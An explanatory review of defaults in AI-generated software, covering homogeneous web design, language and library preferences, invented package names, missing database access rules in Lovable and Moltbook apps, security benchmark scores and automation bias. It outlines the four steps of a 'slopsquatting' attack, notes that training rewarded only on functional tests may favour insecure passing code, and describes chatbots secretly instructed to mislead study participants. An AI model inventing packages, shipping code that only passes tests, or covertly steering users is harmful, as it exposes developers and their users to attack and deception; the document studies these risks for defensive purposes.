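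Outside researchers could test whether Tailwind code in the training data helps explain the colour. They could count the colours in the Tailwind code of an open training collection, such as the one for Olmo 3, or ask a model for the same page with Tailwind, with another framework and with no framework. Even a positive result would not explain the Inter font or the icon cards.

Anthropic's broader explanation is that safe, inoffensive designs dominate the web pages in the training data, and Claude samples from this "high-probability center" when given no direction. Token probabilities produce other defaults in the same way. This explains a plain font and a white background well, but it explains purple less well, because purple is not an obviously safe choice and would have to be common in the particular kind of code that the model imitates. The two explanations are compatible, but Anthropic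 gives no measurements for its own and doesn't say which stage of training matters most.

### Tests of models' design choices

Informal counts suggest that different models have different defaults. *Claude Frontend Aesthetics Benchmark*, by dmwyatt, found the font Inter in eight of ten pages that Claude made. Default Taste's *gemini flash* covers 94 pages from Google's Gemini Flash, which were mostly grey, blue and white, and only 9.6% had gradients. The site's first tip for avoiding the usual look is not to use Arial. The most common blue, `#007bff`, is the standard button colour in version 4 of Bootstrap, an older framework. This match is weak evidence that models can pick up colours from frameworks.

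Ten pages is also a very small sample. Ad Astra Research (2026), which scores generated pages against a list of rules, decided that three to five pages per model and condition were too few to distinguish a real improvement from chance, and increased the number to thirty.

Colour choice can also depend on the user. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) examined 120 personal websites that models made for users with different demographic details. Pink and purple appeared only on websites for women, and purple was associated especially with young women.

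Two larger experiments measured overall similarity instead of counting features such as purple or Inter. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) compared the pages that five tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Vercel's v0, made for the same 24 design tasks. The average visual distance between pairs of tools ranged from 0.119 to 0.151, and the layout distance from 0.181 to 0.211. Colour varied more, from 20.6 to 39.7 on a different scale. The researchers concluded that the tools converge in appearance and layout.

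The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. A narrow range means that every pair of tools differed by about the same amount, which could be large or small. To tell which, the researchers would have needed pages that human designers had made for the same tasks, and they acknowledge that they had none. They also told the tools not to use outside frameworks, so the experiment can't test the Tailwind explanation.

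*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) measures how much a single model repeats itself. The researchers had a language model generate requests, each with the text and images for a page, and filtered them to a set of 100. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, then made ten pages for each request. The researchers used the Vendi Score to estimate how many distinct designs each set of ten contained, from 1 if the pages were identical to 10 if they had nothing in common. Based on screenshots, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4 and Kimi K2.6 scored 3.2. Some similarity is unavoidable because all ten pages had the same content, but the controlled test still shows limited variety in current models.

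### Why banning one font leads to another

Anthropic's remedy is a prompt of about 400 tokens. It tells Claude to avoid Inter, Roboto, Arial, purple gradients on white and predictable layouts, and to choose distinctive fonts, a dominant colour with sharp accents, and backgrounds with some depth. Anthropic offers it as a Skill, a file of instructions that Claude loads only when it is relevant to the task.

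Rajasekaran (2025) had published the same prompt three weeks earlier in *Prompting for frontend aesthetics*. Both guides show pages made with and without it, but neither reports how often the prompt works. In *How We Escaped the Purple Prison of AI Frontends*, YouWare complains that Claude Sonnet kept producing purple gradients however detailed the request was, but doesn't report how often this happened. Both companies have products to sell.

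Anthropic reports that even when told to avoid certain patterns, Claude can settle on another common choice, such as the font Space Grotesk. The 400-token prompt therefore includes a specific warning against Space Grotesk.

Telling a model not to use its default font can make its second choice the new default. Suppose a model chooses Inter 60% of the time, Space Grotesk 20%, and ten other fonts 2% each. If an instruction removes Inter and changes nothing else, each remaining share is divided by 0.4 so that the total is 100% again. Space Grotesk rises to 50%, and each of the others to only 5%. GPT-4o made a similar switch with random numbers when it moved from 42 to 37. A real instruction also shifts the other probabilities, so the new favourite won't always be the old second choice.

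In this case, Anthropic's own advice may have contributed. A shorter prompt about fonts in the same article bans Inter and recommends Space Grotesk for pages that should look like code. Naming a font as a good example makes the model more likely to use it.

One prohibition can also lead to more. OpenAI's *Frontend prompt instructions*, written for GPT-5.5, tell the model to limit purple and purple-blue gradients, as well as palettes dominated by beige and cream, dark blue and slate, or brown and orange. They rule out decorative glowing orbs and cards inside other cards. OpenAI doesn't explain how the list arose, but it may have grown as the model shifted from one default palette to another.

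Triaridis and colleagues use random selection instead of prohibitions. A model first compares existing web pages and lists the features that vary between them. A separate program then draws a combination of features, based on how often they occur in those pages, and the model builds a page to match. As with a secure password generator, the random choice happens outside the language model.

Features from 10,000 simple synthetic pages raised the visual score from 2.4 to 4.1 for GPT-5.5 and from 3.2 to 4.1 for Kimi. Features from 484 more realistic pages raised GPT-5.5's score only to 3.5 and barely helped Kimi. A higher score therefore doesn't mean the pages are closer to the real web.

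The researchers also tried simply asking for variety, using folding chairs instead of websites. When they told GPT-6 Astra to make each of 20 digital chairs different from the previous ones, the designs became more varied, but their average quality rating fell from 82 to 71. With sampled features, the chairs were even more varied and the average rating was 84. An AI agent rated the chairs, and human judges might have rated them differently.

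### How common the look is on real websites

The best count of the look in production comes from Show HN, the section of the programmers' forum Hacker News where people present their own projects. In 2026, Krebs, in *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns*, checked 1,590 recently submitted pages against 16 rules based on designers' answers about which features they associated with AI. A program opened each page in a browser and read the fonts, colours and structure from the code. No language model judged the pages, so the same page should always get the same result.

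Krebs found four or more of the patterns on 22% of the pages, two or three on 32%, and one or none on 46%. Separate figures for about 500 pages show which patterns were most common:

| Pattern | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| Gradient backgrounds or headline text | 28.0% |
| Centred headline area in Inter or a similar font | 23.5% |
| Standard shadcn/ui components | 23.5% |
| Dark background with medium-grey text | 20.3% |
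| Grid of identical cards with icons | 20.1% |
| Space Grotesk, Fraunces and three other fashionable fonts | 15.8% |
| Purple or indigo buttons and links | 10.7% |

Purple, the most notorious of these features, was on only about one page in nine, while nearly one in six used a font from the fashionable group. Rajasekaran's guide recommends two of those fonts, Space Grotesk and Fraunces, as ways to avoid a generic look. This doesn't show that the guide spread them, but it illustrates a problem with widely shared prompts, which give every user the same alternatives.

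The rules can't show that a model made a page. People chose Inter, gradients and icon cards long before they had coding agents, and a model with a good design prompt may trigger none of the rules. Krebs estimates from a manual check that perhaps 5–10% of the results are false positives, but someone looking at a page can confirm only that a card has a coloured edge, not whether a person or a model put it there.

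The patterns also tend to occur together. For instance, the shadcn/ui component collection supplies a recognisable set of styles, so installing it could by itself trigger several rules. Four patterns are therefore weaker evidence than four independent signs would be.

The survey also has no baseline from before coding agents. The 22% of Show HN pages with four or more of the patterns would be much stronger evidence of the agents' influence if the share in 2019 had been 2% than if it had been 15%. Krebs has published the code, so someone could run it on archived copies of old Show HN pages. Even then, changes in design fashion or in who submits projects could explain part of any difference. Krebs attributes a large increase in submissions to Claude Code.

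### Websites were already growing alike

Fashion and shared tools had made websites more similar well before language models could build them. For *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* (2021), Goree, Crandall and colleagues collected more than 200,000 archived images of about 10,000 websites from 2003 to 2019. To compare two layouts, their software divided each page into nested rectangles and calculated how much it would have to add, delete or change to turn one page into the other.

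Among 100 company websites with the most complete records, this layout distance fell by 44% between 2010 and 2019. The average difference in colour fell by 32% between 2008 and 2019. Until 2007, the sites grew less alike. Layouts also converged in separate samples of popular and award-nominated websites, but colours did not. All three samples were mostly American and in English.

Goree and colleagues think shared code libraries, such as Bootstrap, were a major cause. In years when sites used more similar libraries, they also looked more similar, with a correlation of 0.77. This alone is weak evidence, because any two things that both increase after 2007 will be correlated. Stronger evidence is that pairs of sites tended to have more similar layouts when both used Bootstrap. The sites' own code grew less alike, so they weren't simply copying one another.

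The researchers also interviewed 11 experienced web designers. One recalled that many software engineers moved into web design around 2012 to 2014 and relied too much on framework defaults because they had little design experience. People who build websites with a language model today are in a similar position, except that the model may also choose the framework for them.

These data end in 2019, so they can't show whether models have sped up the convergence. Their colour measurements can be roughly compared with those of the AI tools' pages, because Imteyaz and colleagues later used much the same measure. In 2016, the average colour distance between two company websites was about 33. The tools' pages for the same task differed by 21 to 40, depending on the pair of tools. The calculations may not match exactly, but some tools seem to have differed from each other in colour at least as much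 as unrelated companies did, which counts against the idea that every AI-generated page is purple.

### What a common look saves and costs

A familiar design has advantages. Goree points out in The Conversation that visitors learn to use a conventional site more quickly, and that popular libraries usually meet accessibility standards better than individual developers do. Krebs considers the patterns uninspired but not really bad, because people testing a business idea have never needed an original design, and their pages all looked like Bootstrap before AI. Someone who could not have afforded a designer now gets a presentable page in minutes.

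The usability argument, however, also depends on how the pages work. Imteyaz and colleagues checked whether the tools' pages met basic requirements for interaction, such as preventing errors and showing users what the system is doing. On the eight tasks that focused on interaction, four of the five tools met at most one of 16 requirements. The ban on outside libraries probably made the requirements harder to meet, but a conventional appearance doesn't guarantee that a page works as visitors expect.

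The common look most directly harms a business by making it hard to tell from its competitors. Anthropic warns that the generic look weakens a brand and makes a page easy to recognise as AI-generated and dismiss. No experiment here measured whether visitors dismiss such pages. The text can also be harder to read. Krebs's list includes dark pages with "barely passing" contrast between text and background, though Krebs tested the colours and not how well people could read the text.

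Defaults can also displace local conventions. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of models producing a sparse, minimalist page for a Japanese website and justifying it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design often favours pages dense with information. A user who didn't know this might take the explanation as a sign that the model had considered the audience. Partly for this reason, Shin and colleagues want design tools to question users about such choices before finishing a page.

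In January 2026, Wathan said that Tailwind was more popular than ever, but that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80% (quoted in Willison, 2026). People discover the company's paid products through the documentation. Coding agents may well explain part of the fall, since a developer whose agent writes the Tailwind code has little reason to open the documentation or see the other colours Tailwind offers.

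## Invented packages and missing access rules in generated software

A web page's purple color is easy to see, but the code behind the page contains other defaults that its owner may never look at. These include repeated choices, such as using the same programming language for every project, and repeated omissions. For example, a model may leave out the rule that stops one user from reading another's data, because nobody asked for it and the application works without it.

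### Familiar languages and libraries

Python is easy to write but comparatively slow, so programmers usually prefer languages such as C++ or Rust when speed matters. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write the initial code for five projects that the researchers considered a poor fit for Python. Each model answered each request 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model ever used Rust. For one project, a trading platform that has to react quickly, seven of the eight models chose Python most often.

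When asked to rank languages for these projects, the same models rarely ranked Python highly, and their first recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. GPT-4o showed a similar gap, describing random distributions much better than it sampled from them. A user can probably avoid the default by first asking which language suits the project and then naming that language in the request.

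Twist and colleagues also gave the models 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library, which is a collection of ready-made code. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. For individual models, up to 45% of NumPy use was in such tasks. The main prompt included an instruction to use an outside library, which may have encouraged this, although other wordings gave similar preferences. A solution with NumPy can also be perfectly good.

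The models rarely used newer libraries. They used pandas, a library for handling tables of data, in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer alternative whose popularity on GitHub was growing twice as fast. For web servers, they used the older Flask in 88% of answers and the newer FastAPI in 9%. This is better evidence of narrow choices than the number of libraries each model used. The researchers consider that number, 32 to 39 across all the tasks, a lack of diversity, but the reference solutions used only 34, so it doesn't show that the models' choices were unusually narrow.

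A familiar library is often a sensible choice, since other programmers know it and people have had years to find its faults. Defaulting to one does the most harm when a project has special needs and the person who requested the software can't judge the choice of library. These results come from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which weren't working as agents. Twist and colleagues mention early evidence that agents working in existing projects use a wider range of libraries.

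The cause is uncertain. Python first led GitHub by number of contributors in 2024, so an even sample of older code would not obviously favour it this strongly. Twist and colleagues suspect that model developers select extra Python for pretraining or encourage its use in later training, but they couldn't examine the training data.

### Package names that don't exist

Models also recommend libraries that nobody has written. Programmers download most libraries as packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Running `pip install` with a package's name downloads that package from PyPI. If the model invented the name, the command normally fails and the developer learns of the mistake.

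Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. Half of the requests were questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and half were based on descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were not in the package registries. Counted without repeats, there were 205,474 invented names.

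Like references, package names are easy to imitate, because many combine a product's name with a word for what the package does. When Spracklen and colleagues later asked four models whether packages existed, three judged more than 75% of the names correctly. A model can therefore invent a package name that it would often identify as false if asked.

In the newest measurements, leading models invent far fewer names than small open ones:

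| Measurement | Models | Share of package names that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 3 commercial models | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 13 open models | 21.7% |
| Churilov, 2026 | 5 recent models | 3.6–5.0%, depending on the model |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, 2026, Python only | 8 models, including small open ones | 24.7% |

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reused the earlier prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as Gemini and GPT. Not all open models have improved, however, since *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) still found a high rate in a group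 that included models with only 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters.

The rates for 2024 and 2026 are not fully comparable because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues avoided import statements and questioned the models instead. An import statement doesn't always use the package's name. For instance, `import yaml` is correct Python, but the package is called PyYAML. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted 26 such names among the 127 that all five models had supposedly invented. After checking every name against the live registries, Churilov reduced the list to 104.

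### Why a repeated name helps an attacker

An invented reference stays false, but anyone can make an invented package real by registering its name. A stranger can use this to attack developers without contacting them:

1. The attacker asks a model many programming questions and collects the package names that don't exist.
2. The attacker uploads a malicious package to the registry under one of those names.
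3. A developer asks a similar question, and the model recommends the same name.
4. The developer, or a coding agent, installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer.

The attack depends on the third step. Suppose 1,000 developers ask similar questions and each receives an invented package name. If the names are all different, an attacker who registers one reaches one developer, but if half the answers contain the same name, registering that name reaches 500. *PackMonitor* (2026) likewise notes that attackers can collect frequently invented names and register them in advance.

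Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Many of these names are therefore stable defaults, and many others are chance errors. An attacker can tell which are which by repeating the prompt.

Models can invent package names even when they always choose the most likely token, because an invented name can be the most likely continuation. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, models with this setting invented 19.3% of Python package names. The same prompt should then produce the same invented name every time. Giving the models retrieved information reduced the rate to 11.5%.

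The 43% figure is limited because it comes from identical prompts, while real developers word their questions differently, and from four models that are now old. In the newer study, Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the results can't show how often one model repeats itself. They do show that all five models invented the same 104 names somewhere in their answers, so one package registered under such a name could in principle reach users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Each registry has its own rules, which may prevent outsiders from registering some of these names.

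The attack is cheap. Registration is free and requires only an email address, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload. Churilov estimates that querying the models at the study's scale would cost about $1,160. A tool that checks only whether a package exists will accept the name once the attacker has registered it.

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, showed that people do install such packages. Models had repeatedly recommended `huggingface-cli`, a plausible name for a command-line tool from the AI company Hugging Face, but no package with that name existed. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name in January 2024, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison (2024). Automated systems also download packages, so probably fewer than 30,000 people installed it.

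The attack was named "slopsquatting" in April 2025. In *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, Nesbitt (2025) recalls discussing with Seth Larson how a registry's logs of failed requests could reveal the most valuable invented names. Larson suggested the word, and Nesbitt posted it online.

So far, attackers don't seem to have rushed to register these names. Churilov's list of invented names was accidentally public for six months, which allowed a comparison between published and unpublished names. About 1% of the names in each group became real packages within six months. Publication may still have raised the rate slightly, but probably not by more than 2.5 percentage points. Some of the new packages may be ordinary projects that share a name with an invented one by coincidence.

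At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had removed. Because the packages existed first, models may have learned the names from them or from articles about them, so the overlap doesn't prove that attackers got the names from a model. Someone published a malicious package under one other invented name after Churilov had run the models. That fits slopsquatting better, though it could be a coincidence.

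### How an application can work without an access rule

An invented package causes an error until somebody registers a package under that name. A missing access rule may cause no error at all, because functional tests check that the application does what its users want and don't usually check whether it blocks forbidden actions.

Suppose an application stores notes for two users, Alice and Bob, in one database table. Each row contains a note and its owner. In a traditional design, only the company's server can query the database, and the server controls what each user can see. Many vibe-coded applications instead use Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets the user's browser query them directly. The browser sends a key that anyone can find in the page's code. Supabase makes this key public by design, so the database itself has to control who can read each row.

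Row-level security controls which rows a database returns to a user. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025-48757* gives an example rule with the condition `user_id = auth.uid()`, which means that the owner recorded in the row must be the signed-in user. The database tests this condition for each row before returning it.

| Request to the database | Result without the rule | Result with the rule |
|---|---|---|
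| Alice's page asks for Alice's notes | Alice's notes | Alice's notes |
| Alice changes the request to ask for all notes | Alice's and Bob's notes | Alice's notes |
| A stranger who isn't signed in asks for all notes | Alice's and Bob's notes | Nothing |

A test that signs in as Alice and checks for Alice's notes makes only the first request, so it passes with or without the access rule. Bob's notes never appear on Alice's screen, because the page doesn't request them. Someone has to try the second or third request to find the fault. Functional tests miss passwords that a model has written into settings files for the same reason.

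An access rule can also exist but give no protection. If its condition is simply `true`, the database accepts every request, and a tool that checks only whether a rule exists won't detect the problem.

### Lovable

The service Lovable builds web applications from written instructions. In March 2025, Matt Palmer of the software company Replit examined Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. By changing one request, Palmer could read the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague, Kody Low, then checked other projects from Lovable's public showcase.

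*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a script that opened the home pages of 1,645 projects, recorded their requests to outside services, and changed those requests to fetch all the data. It found 303 exposed database addresses in 170 of the projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for other services.

This percentage could be too low, since the script didn't sign in or look beyond home pages. It could also include some harmless cases, because a table such as a product list may be public on purpose. The showcase was not a random sample of Lovable's projects. But the individual cases were real, and a Palantir engineer independently found the same kind of fault and publicly demonstrated it on 14 April by extracting people's home addresses and debt amounts.

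According to Palmer, Lovable first denied the problem on Twitter, then deleted its replies and took down Linkable. It acknowledged Palmer's email but never answered it. On 24 April, Lovable released a security scanner, which Palmer says checked whether a project had any row-level rule but not whether the rule was correct. A month later, Linkable was back online and charged a fee, but Palmer could still add a record marked as paid without paying. Palmer published the flaw on 29 May. Replit also sells AI tools for building software, so Palmer may have had a commercial interest in criticising Lovable, but the engineer's separate discovery supports the main finding.

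INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. It also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That may be correct under the contract, but accepting responsibility doesn't give customers the ability to protect the data. Palmer suspected that many users didn't understand row-level security, and people often choose a service like Lovable because it doesn't require such knowledge.

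It is unclear how much of the omission came from the language model, because Lovable's instructions to the model and the database's initial settings could also have contributed. Palmer wrote in the formal report that generated projects could have weak rules unless the user asked for better ones, so weak rules were a default of the service as a whole.

### Moltbook

Ten months later, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lacked the same protection. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write one line of code" for the site, according to SecurityBrief UK. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's Supabase key in the page's code and used it to query the database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the researchers had administrator-level access because no row-level rules restricted them. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the fault independently.

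Moltbook's database exposed 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and 1.5 million keys that let anyone post as the site's agents. Some conversations contained keys for OpenAI's services, so the fault also endangered accounts outside Moltbook. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, so the number of people affected was much smaller than the number of keys.

Moltbook responded much faster than Lovable had. Wiz contacted it at 21:48 UTC, and Moltbook finished the last of four rounds of fixes at 01:00. The first round protected the most sensitive tables, but Wiz then found that it could still edit other users' posts, and later that other tables were still open. Wiz traced the incident to a single Supabase setting. Schlicht's remark about not writing code isn't enough to establish whether his AI tools ever suggested changing that setting.

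Neither case shows that models omit access rules more often than people do. Showing that would require running the same scan on hand-written Supabase applications, which neither Palmer nor Wiz did.

### How often working code is also secure

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between working and secure code with SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 security flaws that people had introduced into open-source Python projects and later repaired. For each task, the researchers removed the affected feature and asked a coding agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the flaw. They then ran the usual functional tests, plus security tests based on the original repair.

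The study tested four models in each of three agent programs. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in SWE-agent, solved the most tasks (57.0%), but its solutions were both working and secure for only 11.8% of tasks. A user who accepted every solution that passed the functional tests would therefore have accepted a security flaw about 79% of the time. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* quotes 61% and 10.5%, from an earlier version of the study.

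One of the flaws was in a password check for Django, a widely used framework for websites. The agent's code correctly rejected accounts without a usable password but did so immediately, while the secure version performs a dummy calculation first. An attacker could learn which usernames exist by measuring the response time. Both versions pass a functional test because both correctly refuse the login.

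SusVibes contains only features that a person once got wrong, so it can't show how often agents write insecure code in general. *BaxBench* (2025) builds its tasks from combinations of 28 kinds of application and 14 programming frameworks rather than from past flaws, and asks models to write the complete server side. Even the leading models among the 11 tested rarely produced code that was both correct and secure.

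Training may contribute to this gap. If reinforcement learning rewards code only for passing functional tests, an insecure solution that passes gets the same score as a secure one. A comparison of two Gemini models fits this explanation. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved about twice as many SusVibes tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all four models could solve, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's working solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, averaged over the three agent programs. This evidence is indirect, since neither the training data nor the rewards are public, and the security comparison covers only a subset of the tasks.

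### Current scores

Scores have risen considerably in 2026. The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks from 108 projects and publishes the results in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) adds results for newer models, up to September.

| Agent program and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
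|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that even for Fable 5.1, more than half of the working solutions failed the security tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came just behind it. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced the same number of working solutions in the same agent program, but GPT-5.5 produced about twice as many secure ones, so a high functional score does not reliably indicate security.

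One of the tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved securely required an access rule. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, had once made its error log available to anyone on the network. The agent read the code that serves files, noticed that this route skipped the login check, and used a different route that required users to sign in. The request didn't mention the problem, so the agent had to examine the surrounding code to find it.

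Scores on this benchmark need careful interpretation because models may have memorised the original repairs, which are public. Endor Labs looks for signs of memorisation and removes the affected solutions. This adjustment lowered Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%. The adjustment is uncertain because it relies partly on a language model's judgement. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes how Endor Labs had to rescore earlier results after finding memorised repairs and errors in its security scoring.

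Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so low scores help its business. But its results for Claude Sonnet 4 are similar to those of the university researchers who created SusVibes, and it has also reported the recent improvement.

### The effect of security reminders

Asking for security helps less than one might expect. The main SusVibes experiment already included a general reminder to consider security, so 11.8% is not the score of an agent without one. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger instructions with Claude 4 Sonnet:

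| Instruction | Working | Working and secure | Number of secure solutions out of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 22 |
| Identify likely weaknesses first, then write the code | 50.0% | 14.5% | 27 |
| Avoid the specific type of weakness in this task | 55.4% | 15.1% | 28 |

The best instruction added only six secure solutions, and some of that difference could be chance. It also required knowing the type of weakness in advance, and a person who is vibe coding usually doesn't know it. When the agent had to identify the risks itself, it chose about seven types per task, although each task usually had only one correct type, and it still often missed that one.

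The reminders made working solutions more likely to be secure. When the agent identified weaknesses first, the share of working solutions that were secure rose from 21% to 29%. But the agent also broke some features that had worked before, which cancelled out part of the gain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may have focused on security and neglected other requirements.

Endor Labs also tells its agents to follow security best practices, so the 37.4% for Fable 5.1 was scored with a reminder. Neither benchmark therefore shows how current agents perform when a user doesn't mention security. These experiments didn't test specific instructions such as "users may read only their own notes", but one might work better than a general instruction because it makes the protection a stated requirement that a functional test can check.

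### Comparison with code written by people

SusVibes can't provide a fair human baseline. It includes only tasks where a person's first version worked but was insecure, so the original programmers would score 100% for working code and 0% for secure code. The repaired versions would score 100% on both, but the programmers who fixed them already knew about the flaw. An agent that writes a third of these features securely has avoided some mistakes that people made, but it might also make mistakes in features that people got right the first time, which the benchmark leaves out.

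The best available comparison is between programmers with and without AI help. Spracklen and colleagues cite research in which AI-assisted programming led to less secure code. That research predates today's agents, and its finding about programmers' confidence concerns how people review code. For a current baseline, researchers would need to give people and agents the same new tasks and instructions, then run security tests that neither had seen.

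There is no fair baseline for invented packages either, because none of these studies measured how often programmers make up a package name without a model's help. People do mistype package names, and attackers have exploited this for more than a decade by registering common misspellings. A misspelling is usually one or two letters away from a real name, so a registry can look for new packages with suspiciously similar names. That check can miss an invented name, which may resemble no existing package.

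## Why people accept outputs they could check

Most of the people in the earlier cases could have caught some of the faults. Anyone who read the first line of the battery article would have seen the leftover chatbot text, and searching for a title usually shows within a minute whether a reference exists. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for over-reliance on automated output, and were studying it decades before ChatGPT. A person with this bias may follow wrong advice, or may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The term describes the behaviour but doesn't explain it, and accepting an output unchecked is sometimes a sensible use of time.

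### When a check is worth the effort

On average, a check pays off when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the output contains a fault, *d* is the chance that this person would catch it, *L* is the loss the fault would cause, and *c* is the time and other resources that checking takes. The left side is the average loss that the check prevents.

Suppose a volunteer asks an AI service to build a membership site for a sports club. About one in ten of the Lovable projects that Palmer scanned exposed data, so this example puts the chance of a missing access rule at 10%. The other numbers are invented. A leak would cost the club $2,000, and checking for the missing rule takes an hour, worth $40.

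| Who checks | Chance of a fault | Chance of catching it | Average loss prevented | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who has never heard of access rules | 10% | 5% | $10 | $40 |
| Web developer | 10% | 80% | $160 | $40 |

The volunteer is better off accepting the site, even though the risk is the same as for the developer. Paying a developer up to $160 for the hour would be better still, but the volunteer would have to know there was something to look for.

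People seldom know these numbers, so they act on a rough impression. An output that looks finished makes a fault seem unlikely. If users don't know the model made a choice, they won't consider whether it was wrong. A check may also seem to take more effort than it's worth, and when outputs arrive faster than anyone can read them, there isn't time for every worthwhile check.

### Answers that look finished

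The most direct measurements of people following wrong AI answers come from Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think of 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

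This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have thought of the tempting answer themselves. A fairer baseline is the people who worked alone, who got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. Assuming that having it available made no difference on those puzzles, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points when people asked for it. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), even though it was wrong about half the time.

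Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The experiment measured which answers people gave, not how much they thought about them, so it can't distinguish people who barely checked the answer from those who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave also suspect that fluent, confident wording encourages acceptance, but they didn't vary the wording, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from it.

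### Choices the user doesn't notice

People can test an output and still overlook a choice the model made. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave programmers, mostly students, five short tasks involving security. After exclusions, 33 participants had an assistant running on an early OpenAI model and 14 had no assistant.

One task was to write code to digitally sign a message, which requires unpredictable random numbers. The assistant often used libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure. One participant received code that wouldn't run, used the error message to identify the missing library, and wrote tests. The code passed, so the participant submitted it, but the tests checked only whether the signature worked, not whether the random numbers were safe.

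The published percentages imply that 17 of the 18 fully working solutions from the assistant group had unsafe random numbers, compared with six of nine from the other group. The mistake was also common without the assistant, though less so, and the groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote secure code less often than people without it. In a database task, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code that let attackers insert their own commands, compared with 7% (one person) of those without it. When Perry and colleagues combined all the tasks and controlled for experience, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. The researchers assessed security by examining the code,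 while the confidence ratings were self-reported. The assistant is several generations old, so the size of the effect may be different with current tools.

A model's output can also carry an opinion that the user doesn't notice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is either good or bad. A separate group of 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers later answered a survey about their own views. The assistant's opinion affected both what people wrote and the views they reported in the survey.

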